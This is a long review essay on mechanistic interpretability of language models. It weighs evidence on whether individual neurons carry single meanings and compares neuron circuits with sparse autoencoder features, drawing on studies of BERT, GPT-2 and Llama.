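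Their best evidence about individual coordinates is the score of the best coordinate for each concept. This score averaged between 0.85 and 0.88 across the models, while the best score for random sets of tokens rarely exceeded 0.65. The random sets control for the search through thousands of coordinates, but not for the similarity between activation vectors of tokens with related meanings, which would raise the best score on rotated axes too. Repeating the search on the same tokens after a random rotation would show how much the score depends on the original axes. If the residual streams of these models resemble those that de Varda and colleagues tested, the original axes would probably score slightly higher.

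## How a neuron can seem to have a meaning it lacks

A rotation control can show that a neuron fits a concept better than random directions do, but someone has to propose the concept first. Researchers usually do this by collecting the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. This method is quick, but the resulting label may not fit the neuron's activations on a different dataset.

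### A label that changes with the texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe such a case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. The researchers studied 768 neurons, the coordinates of the final layer's output for a special token at the start of each sentence. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave it the highest values.

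Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that open with a date and report an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. Among sentences from novels, it was most active on those in which characters take something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a song neuron.

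To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each group of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the groups of strongest examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the groups of random sentences. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

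Random directions gave similar-looking examples as often as neurons did, as in the image networks that Szegedy and colleagues examined. These neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, and MLP neurons might give similar-looking examples more often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. A linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart from BERT's activations, so each occupies its own region of the space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different place in each. The second cause they propose is that BERT puts similar sentences close together, as image networks do with images. To test this, they measured how close a direction's top sentences were to each other, compared with their nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference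 is statistically significant, but both values are so low that closeness can hardly be the whole explanation. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found patterns in 56% of the directions, and another listed an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions kept a meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each common word occurred in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four datasets. Random orderings would do this less than once in ten million cases. However, the count does not include random directions, which might do this as often as neurons. Still, this method is a better way to look for meaning than reading ten sentences, because it uses the neuron's whole range of values and several kinds of text.

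### Information the model does not use

A label can hold up on every dataset and still describe something that makes no difference to the model. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in two multilingual models related to BERT. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer by how much each seemed to matter for a property, using three methods:

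- The linear ranking trains a linear classifier to predict the property and sorts the coordinates by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking adds one coordinate at a time, always the one that most helps a classifier that assumes bell-curve activations.
- The ranking by averages uses no classifier and puts first the coordinates whose average values differ most between, say, past and present tense.

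Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by giving a classifier only the top few and measuring its accuracy. The Gaussian ranking did best on this test for small sets of neurons. But accuracy also depends on the classifier. In some cases, the Gaussian classifier did better with neurons in random or even reversed order than the linear classifier did with the neurons it ranked highest. The Gaussian classifier also tended to memorise which word had which label, and could do so even when the researchers had assigned the labels at random.

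Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top coordinates while the model was running. They shifted each one towards its average for the other value of the property, for example to turn "makes" into "made", and counted how often the predicted word changed in the intended property but kept its dictionary form. In multilingual BERT, the ranking by averages usually did best on this test and the Gaussian ranking usually did worst. For grammatical number in Spanish at layer 12, shifting the top 140 coordinates of the Gaussian ranking succeeded for 16% of words, while shifting the top 80 coordinates of the ranking by averages succeeded for 40%. So the coordinates that best help a classifier detect a property are not always the ones that can be used to change the model's output.

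They also set coordinates to zero. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 could usually be zeroed without any increase in errors. This doesn't show that the model ignores them. The experiment did not hide the words that the model had to predict, so the model could mostly copy its input, and copying may survive a lot of damage. Other coordinates may also hold the same information. The shifts, by contrast, may overstate a coordinate's role. The highest-ranked coordinate moved by eight times the difference between the two averages, and a shift that large shows that a coordinate can change the output, not that it normally does.

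A neuron can encode a concept that the model doesn't use. This shows up when changing the neuron's value fails to change the behaviour that its label predicts. The sentiment neuron passes this test, since fixing its value changed the tone of the generated reviews. A classifier's accuracy alone could not have shown that the neuron affects the model's output.

### Descriptions that fit only the strongest activations

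Reading examples by hand is slow, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises their three-step procedure.

1. GPT-4 sees passages in which the neuron is active, together with its activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
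2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and a passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

According to OpenAI's post of the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good descriptions were "not very interesting".

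One in 300 is not a reliable estimate of the share of GPT-2's neurons that match a concept, because a neuron can score low for several reasons. It may respond to many unrelated things, or GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern. OpenAI reports that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

A high score can also mislead. OpenAI says that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which leaves out weaker activations. Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop" and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group working on the same problem, explains the error with a similar case, in which a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" but is described as "the word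 stop".

Suppose a unit is on at "stop" when it follows a word like "don't" or "won't", and off otherwise, and that one in ten occurrences of "stop" follows such a word. In the passages that activate the unit most, every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", so the broad description, that the unit responds to "stop", predicts the activations perfectly and scores 1. In ordinary text, nine out of ten of its predictions are wrong, and the correlation falls to about 0.32. A search for the strongest activations never finds the passages where the description fails. Scoring it on random text too, and on near misses such as "stop" after "please", exposes the error.

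*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron responds to all texts that refer to the described concept and to no others, and, separately, whether the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the concepts they named had little or no effect on the output through those neurons. A description can therefore predict a neuron's top activations well and still explain little about what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI makes the same point with a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit equally well in both cases.

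*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used the same kind of score to compare neurons with other directions in MLP layers, testing between 40 and 150 directions of each kind. Directions learned by sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Even a plausible description can be imperfect, though. One of the sparse coding directions scored 0.38 with the description "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data".

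Later work has mostly dropped the assumption that one description per neuron should be enough. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents. The first lists everything that a neuron's strongest examples might have in common. Others break this list into single conditions and group similar ones, and a last agent rewrites each group's description, using its score as feedback. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised average scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

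These descriptions improve on a single vague label, but they still predict activations only moderately well. Liu and colleagues also characterise a neuron by the texts that activate it strongly, so they still miss what it does when it activates weakly. The number of concepts also depends on how finely the agents divide them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about five concepts per neuron, and the other two models averaged between two and two and a half. This difference might reflect the neurons themselves or only how the clustering handled their descriptions.

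### One word or two concepts

The opposite mistake is to see several concepts where there is only one. OpenAI mentions that a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for. A neuron that responds to "were" in "if I were you" and to "be" in "they insist that he be present" would look polysemantic to someone who had never heard of the subjunctive, though a grammarian could name the concept at once.

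Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigate a more common case. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers seems to mix two concepts, but it may simply respond to the word. To separate the two, they compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money, "bank" by a river |
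| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses, from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. For each pair of sentences, it measured the cosine similarity between the MLP activations at the word in question. In all nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms.

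They express the size of this effect as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

where each term is an average similarity. Suppose that a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds m, independently of each other. The numerator is then w − m and the denominator w + m. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the shared word accounts for about 87% of the added similarity at the start and still for about 65% at the end.

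Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than carry the word over from their input, because R is higher in the first MLP layer than in the token embeddings, which depend only on the word. The evidence is thin. In GPT-2, R is 0.71 for the embeddings, 0.74 in the first layer, and below 0.71 in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, R is lower in every layer than in the embeddings. These numbers also fit a simpler account, in which the identity of the word enters with the embedding and fades as the model adds context. Some of the similarity in GPT-2 is also unavoidable, since the model processes text from left to right. If the clue to the meaning of "bank" comes after the word, no neuron can respond to it at the word itself.

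The researchers first identified neurons that respond consistently to a given word and less to others, without using the labels for the word's senses. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were "sense-blind", meaning that their average activations for the word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Only 0.1% were "sense-selective", with a difference of more than two standard deviations. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of all MLP neurons were sense-selective.

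Some of those few neurons could appear selective by chance. If activations followed a bell curve, about 1.3% of neurons would differ by two standard deviations between senses by chance with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the data. With ten sentences, close to the average in the data, only about 0.03% would. The researchers also tested the neurons by replacing their activations with their averages. Doing this to neurons selective for one sense mostly affected predictions in sentences with that sense, while doing it to sense-blind neurons had little effect on predictions for either sense. The effects were small, but they show that at least some of the selectivity is real.

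Calling these neurons "sense-blind" also overstates how little they distinguish between senses as a group. On 20 ambiguous words in Wikipedia sentences, a classifier that used only the less selective neurons of GPT-2 identified the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the selective ones. Always guessing the more common sense would explain part of that accuracy. But small differences across many neurons can also add up to a clear signal, as they do along any direction that is not aligned with a single neuron.

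Among pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron in this dataset, about 57% shared a word. The figure would be lower for ordinary text, because the dataset consists of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for word form, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative estimate, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest neurons for each word. Still, about nine in ten flagged neurons stayed flagged, so on this evidence shared words cause some errors but don't account for most of the mixing.

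A neuron whose examples look unrelated but contain the same word needs testing on synonyms and on other senses of that word, which is easy to do by eye. Features from sparse autoencoders need the same check, since 18% to 36% of those active on ambiguous words in two models did not distinguish the words' senses.

### Different concepts at different strengths

A neuron that responds to several concepts may respond to each with a different strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a neuron's activations for a given concept often roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts overlap little. For instance, a neuron might take values around 1 on sports news and around 3 on business news. A reader who looked only at the texts that activate it most would then see only business news and miss its response to sports.

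This may be part of what happened with BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest values in one dataset with its ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. The top sentences from different datasets therefore often came from different parts of the neuron's range, and a researcher who pooled the datasets would mostly have seen sentences from the one with the highest values.

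*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses the observation to edit models. Its method changes a neuron only when the neuron's value lies in the range for the target concept, which damages other concepts and general performance much less than disabling the neuron altogether. Some of that advantage must come from changing the neuron less often. A fair comparison would disable the neuron on the same number of tokens, chosen from those where its value lies in another range.

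Whether the model itself distinguishes the ranges is a further matter. A single weight on the neuron passes on 3 as three times as much as 1, not as a different concept. To respond only to middle values, a later layer has to combine several neurons. With a for the neuron's value, the sum

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

is above 0 only when a lies between 1 and 3, and it takes three later neurons to compute. A model could learn this, but clean ranges in a plot do not show that it has. As with the grammatical properties, information can be there for a researcher to read without the model reading it in the same way.

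### Five criteria for one meaning

Much of the disagreement about whether a neuron is monosemantic comes from differing definitions of the word. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, requires a consistent meaning, so that activation reliably corresponds to a specific pattern. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds five criteria in use and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another.

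The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in the largest Pythia model they tested shows how far the criteria can come apart.

| Criterion | The French neuron |
|---|---|
| It is active on a coherent set of inputs | Seems to pass |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Seems to pass, on the kinds of text tested |
| A short description captures its behaviour | Passes with "French text" |
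| It plays a single causal role in the model | Comes close to failing, since removing it barely raised the loss |
| It cannot be split into smaller components | Unknown |

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines monosemanticity by only two conditions. A unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

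By that standard, the French neuron has passed only the least important tests. Removing it has a small effect, but other neurons may carry the same information and make up for its loss, so the causal question remains open. It would be more informative to remove all the French neurons at once, and to check whether this neuron affects only the choice of language or also, say, the gender of articles.

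The condition about splitting depends on what one wants to explain. Someone studying how a model chooses between English and French words may not need a finer category than "French text". Someone studying French grammar might predict the model's output better by separating the neuron's activity on verbs from its activity on nouns, and would then have reason to call the same neuron polysemantic.

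## Explaining behaviour with neurons or with learned directions

To explain a language model's behaviour, researchers must first choose which units to describe. The model's neurons are available without further training, but many are polysemantic. Researchers can instead learn a set of directions from the activations, hoping that each will have a single meaning. Most researchers who trace detailed circuits have learned new directions because they believed neurons were uninterpretable, according to Arora and colleagues, whose experiments give reason to doubt that belief.

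### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for learning directions is the sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Their method approximates each vector x of 512 activations as a sum of directions:

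x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is how active that direction is on the current token, and b is a fixed offset. There can be many more than 512 directions, in which case they overlap. The autoencoder computes the activities in one step,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights and bₑ a learned bias. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

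|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is an L1 penalty, which drives most of the activities to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The triangle from the toy models, with three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, shows how an autoencoder can undo superposition. Suppose the autoencoder has three units whose encoder weights and directions both equal the three feature directions, with all biases at 0. When only feature 1 is active, x is (1, 0) and the units output ReLU(1, −0.5, −0.5), or (1, 0, 0). Each of the three features now has its own unit, which is impossible with only two neurons. When features 1 and 2 are active together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the units output (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct units are active but at half strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The method works best when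 few features are active at once.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They avoided more powerful algorithms because these might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is. This precaution is sensible, but the model may not use every feature that it could read.

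### Features of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the learned features were more monosemantic than the neurons. They argue that several features respond to something specific, affect the output accordingly and correspond to no single neuron. They also argue that the typical feature is interpretable and that the features together explain a non-trivial part of what the layer does. The earlier comparison of automatic descriptions in MLP layers supports the same conclusion, since directions from sparse coding scored higher than both neurons and random directions.

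The model was a favourable case for learned directions because it had only 512 neurons to represent everything in a very broad collection of text, so the pressure towards superposition must have been severe. Some of the improvement may also come from having eight times as many directions as neurons, because each direction can then respond to fewer things and is easier to describe. The autoencoder with 512 directions can be used to check this. If its features are also clearer than the neurons, the directions themselves must be better.

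Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features mean anything, and often the usual summary scores don't either. A useful control is to train the same autoencoder on a network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

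### Error, splitting and absorption

Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks that researchers have since found. The most basic is that the reconstruction is never exact. The L1 penalty alone causes some error. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the training objective is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.1 the autoencoder gives 0.95. Newer designs can avoid this shrinkage but still leave part of the activation unexplained. To keep the model working during an analysis, researchers add the missing part back as an "error term". Nobody can interpret this term, and an important step of the model's computation may pass through it.

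Another drawback is that features can split when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations. A feature such as "French text" may be replaced by narrower ones, such as French news and French dialogue. The set of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size that the researcher chose.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one direction stands for French text and a perpendicular one for the word "Paris", and both have strength 1 on a French sentence about Paris. Two separate units would have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single unit pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activity of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a special unit for "Paris in French", and the general French unit does not activate on that word. Someone who read the general unit's top examples would call it a French detector and miss this exception.

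Autoencoders also take computation to train. A researcher who wants to follow a model through training may need a new autoencoder for each stage, whereas the neurons are available throughout.

### A direct comparison with native coordinates

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features with the model's own coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It used five datasets labelled for parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

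Their main measure is a separability score. For each unit, they estimate the distribution of its activations within each of the k classes. The score is

√( (H(average of the k distributions) − average of their H) / log₂ k )

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A unit scores 0 if its activations look the same in every class and 1 if no two classes overlap. The researchers average this over all units.

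They also tested how selectively they could remove a concept. They used a unit's value to estimate the probability p that the text belongs to the target class, then multiplied the value by 1 − p. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes.

| Gemma-2-2B | Separability: own coordinates | Separability: autoencoder | Selective removal: own coordinates | Selective removal: autoencoder |
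|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.600 | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.709 | 0.347 | 0.601 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.051 | 0.231 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.680 | 0.113 | 0.399 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.621 | 0.079 | 0.507 |

The autoencoder here had about 65,000 units, with an average of 93 active at once. It did better on every measure, but the separability scores are less impressive than they look. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1 by definition, so an autoencoder unit that responds to a single sentence in the whole dataset scores 1 whatever it represents. Among autoencoders of the same width, those with fewer active units scored higher. Fereidouni and colleagues read this as evidence that sparsity separates concepts, but rarely active units would raise the score even if they did not separate concepts. Shuffling the class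 labels and recomputing the score would show how large this effect is.

The removal results are stronger, because the researchers excluded autoencoder units that were active on less than 10% of a concept's texts. With the graded method, the autoencoders did better than the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. When the researchers set the relevant units to zero, the autoencoders did better in only 19 of 40. If each unit represented a single concept, switching units off should have removed that concept and little else. On DeepSeek, removal through the autoencoder was usually more selective but did more damage. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for the same method on the model's own coordinates.

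However, the comparison provides little evidence about MLP neurons, because Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream, which they measured after the last block. Nothing in the architecture makes individual coordinates special there, so learned directions would be expected to explain behaviour better. A fair comparison would need to use MLP activations.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

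Arora and colleagues provide that contest, though they compare the units by how few of them a circuit needs, which is a different matter from how clear they are. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of unfinished sentence in which the next word is a verb:

| Sentence so far | Correct verb | Verb if the bold noun changes number |
|---|---|---|
| The **parents** | are | is |
| The athlete that the **managers** | like | likes |
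| The **athlete** that the managers like | does | do |
| The **secretaries** near the cars | have | has |

The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activation of every unit outside it by that unit's average over a dataset. They treat the same neuron at two different words as two units. If M is the whole model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with all units replaced, then

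faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

and completeness is the same fraction with the circuit's own units replaced and all the others kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can. For example, suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with all units replaced. A circuit that gives 3.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95. If m falls to 0.2 when the circuit is removed, its completeness is 0.05.

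For each task, the researchers scored all units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the highest scores and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They first scored units with Integrated Gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on the changed sentence to its value on the original, and averages the slope of m with respect to that activation over the steps. The score is this average multiplied by the total change in the activation.

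Measured this way, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. Earlier work on circuits had usually compared learned features with MLP outputs, which put neurons at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations give smaller circuits because their axes are privileged.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. When one MLP neuron becomes active, it adds a vector to the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates in this model. If that vector points in an arbitrary direction, its largest 2,048 coordinates contain only about 93% of its squared length. A circuit that needs one MLP activation could therefore need thousands of MLP outputs to capture the same effect. But activations and outputs also differ in number, with 14,336 activations and 4,096 outputs per layer. Randomly rotating the MLP activations would separate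 the two explanations, because it changes the axes but not the number of units. If circuits became much larger after the rotation, the axes would have to be responsible.

### A better way to score neurons

With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching the scoring method to relevance patching (RelP). Integrated Gradients is noisy in deep models and needed ten backward passes through the network, while RelP needs only one.

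RelP calculates slopes in a simplified copy of the model that matches the original on the sentence in question. The copy holds fixed the attention weights, the number by which normalisation divides, and the multiplier that the nonlinear function applies to each neuron's input. The rest of the computation is almost linear, so a single slope describes it well. The exception is the gated MLP, which multiplies two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but crediting each number with its value times its slope gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the slopes here, which brings the total credit back to 6. The researchers use the copy only to choose the units, and they test the finished circuit in the original model.

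With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matched autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs, which improved only slightly with RelP. MLP activations still outperformed MLP outputs when the researchers scored units without the changed sentences, and in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Two hundred is a tiny share of the about 2.75 million neuron activations across 32 layers and six word positions. But the circuit doesn't have to fully explain how the model produces the verb to pass the test. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average keeps whatever the neuron contributes equally to all the sentences, so a neuron that helps the model expect a verb at all need not be in the circuit. The test also replaces only MLP activations, so the attention blocks still move information from the noun to the place where the verb comes. The 200 neurons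 are those in the MLP blocks that make the difference between singular and plural.

The connections among the neurons are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but reading 100,000 connections would take far longer.

### From Dallas to Austin

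Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same task in a different model using transcoders, learned units that imitate what MLP layers compute.

For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers had first excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions and seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. They picked by hand 23 of the 257 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the earlier study: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

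To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the group for states in general did not change the answer.

Neurons in one model fall into the same groups as learned units in another, which is impressive. But the 23 neurons are 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they had clear descriptions, so they aren't evidence that a typical neuron in the circuit has one. Multiplying neurons' activations by −4 also pushes them far from their ordinary values.

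A single neuron in layer 23, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, provides better evidence. The researchers varied its activation only between 0 and twice its normal value on the dataset's 50 questions. For most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A modest change to one coordinate had a large, specific and consistent effect, as fixing the value of the sentiment neuron did in 2017.

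### Few neurons can still have several meanings

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each of them has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects and to Korean text. The agreement sentences contain no Korean, so on this dataset the neuron behaves exactly like one that responds only to plural subjects, and it is included in the circuit. Almost any neuron will seem to have a single meaning if it is tested on a template that varies only one thing.

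A small circuit also does not show that any single neuron represents the concept. If the model represented grammatical number as an even mixture of 200 neurons, the circuit would contain about 200 neurons. That mixture would still be a direction, though one concentrated in far fewer neurons than a random direction, which would involve every neuron in the layer.

The neurons in the agreement circuits show both possibilities. For the sentences about secretaries and cars, Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units, many of which relate to grammar. Neurons in the middle layers tend to track whether the noun at the start of the sentence is singular or plural, and neurons in the last layers tend to track the same property of the coming verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs" and a Russian word for "deep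 blue".

Other neurons are harder to match to a single concept. The highest-scoring neuron is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". Positive and negative values have opposite effects on the output, so one might count each such neuron as two units. Both would be easier to label, but a single coordinate would then have two meanings. One of the five highest-scoring neurons has a negative side with the automatic description 'the word "intellectually" and the token "and"'. The description may have failed, or the neuron may really be mixed, and we can't tell which from the circuit.

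The same result is clearer for addition. The researchers ran the instruction-trained model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 where the neuron worked in reverse. As a control, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers from 2 to 9. Remainders unrelated to decimal digits, such as those after division by 3, gave AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. Searching this many neurons therefore does not produce a match for every arithmetic pattern.

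Within this task, some neurons match a nameable concept very well, but they look different on ordinary text. The neuron for answers ending in 1 had an AUC of 0.999, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists, which has no obvious link to sums ending in 1. The description of the neuron for answers ending in 7 is about years ending in 7 in texts on presidents and history, which could be the same concept, "a number ending in 7", in another setting. Another neuron contributed both to sums ending in 6 and to sums ending in 7.

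Selection also affects how interpretable a circuit seems. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that even in models trained with sparse weights, randomly chosen neurons are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits researchers isolate. Researchers could fairly test whether neurons have single meanings by taking every neuron in a circuit, predicting its behaviour from its role in the task, and checking that prediction on a broad sample of text.

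### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata makes a broader claim for neurons in *Neural networks are already clean*, a 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. According to de Varda and colleagues, he argues that neurons and circuits are already "clean" and interpretable, so researchers should study them directly.

De Varda and colleagues agree that the native axes deserve study but do not go so far. They see the large gap between the native axes and the best rotation as support for methods that look at many units together. They measured the residual stream, so their results can't refute a claim about MLP neurons. The agreement circuits are better evidence on that claim, but they support only part of it, by showing that the neurons are an efficient set of units for locating a behaviour. The first limitation Arora and colleagues list is that a reasonably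 comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically, which would hardly be necessary if each neuron cleanly matched one concept.

### The case for learned directions

Defenders of learned directions can accept nearly all of these experimental results. They can point out that autoencoders are meant to find units with clearer meanings, and that circuit size doesn't measure clarity. If two circuits of 200 units explain a behaviour equally well, the one a person can interpret is better. If each learned feature had one meaning and each neuron had three, a circuit of features would be preferable to a circuit of neurons of the same size.

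They can also object to the choice of autoencoders in the agreement experiment. These decomposed MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but not MLP activations, where the neurons proved so efficient. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on MLP activations. Such an autoencoder could start from the same privileged axes as the neurons and separate the concepts that share a neuron.

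Advocates of learned directions also argue from superposition. When several features share a neuron, no method of scoring neurons can separate them. An autoencoder can have as many units as the available compute allows, and Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 times the number of neurons. On this view, splitting and absorption are faults of the L1 penalty or of particular designs, and better designs might correct them.

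*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the recent turn against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection. The disagreement extends to steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, who led the work on neuron circuits, had also led AxBench, a comparison whose title states that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply whose title claims that autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

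This defence is convincing as a reason to keep developing learned directions, but much of it assumes that the learned features are clearer, which researchers need to test each time. Earlier evidence gives reason for caution, because a substantial minority of autoencoder features active on ambiguous words did not distinguish the words' senses. An autoencoder with more units also offers more chances to find one with a plausible label, just as a search through thousands of neurons does. The error term remains a special problem for explanations of behaviour. In the agreement experiment, the researchers allowed it to join the autoencoder circuits as a unit when its score was high enough, so the faithfulness of any circuit that relies on it comes partly from something nobody has interpreted.

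Arora and colleagues conclude that until researchers know more about what a model's true features are like, they should first get as much as they can from its neurons, and that anyone who proposes a new way to learn features should compare it with MLP neurons. Researchers have often left out this comparison. For example, the main work on tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders did not report what its method would find with neurons in place of the transcoders.

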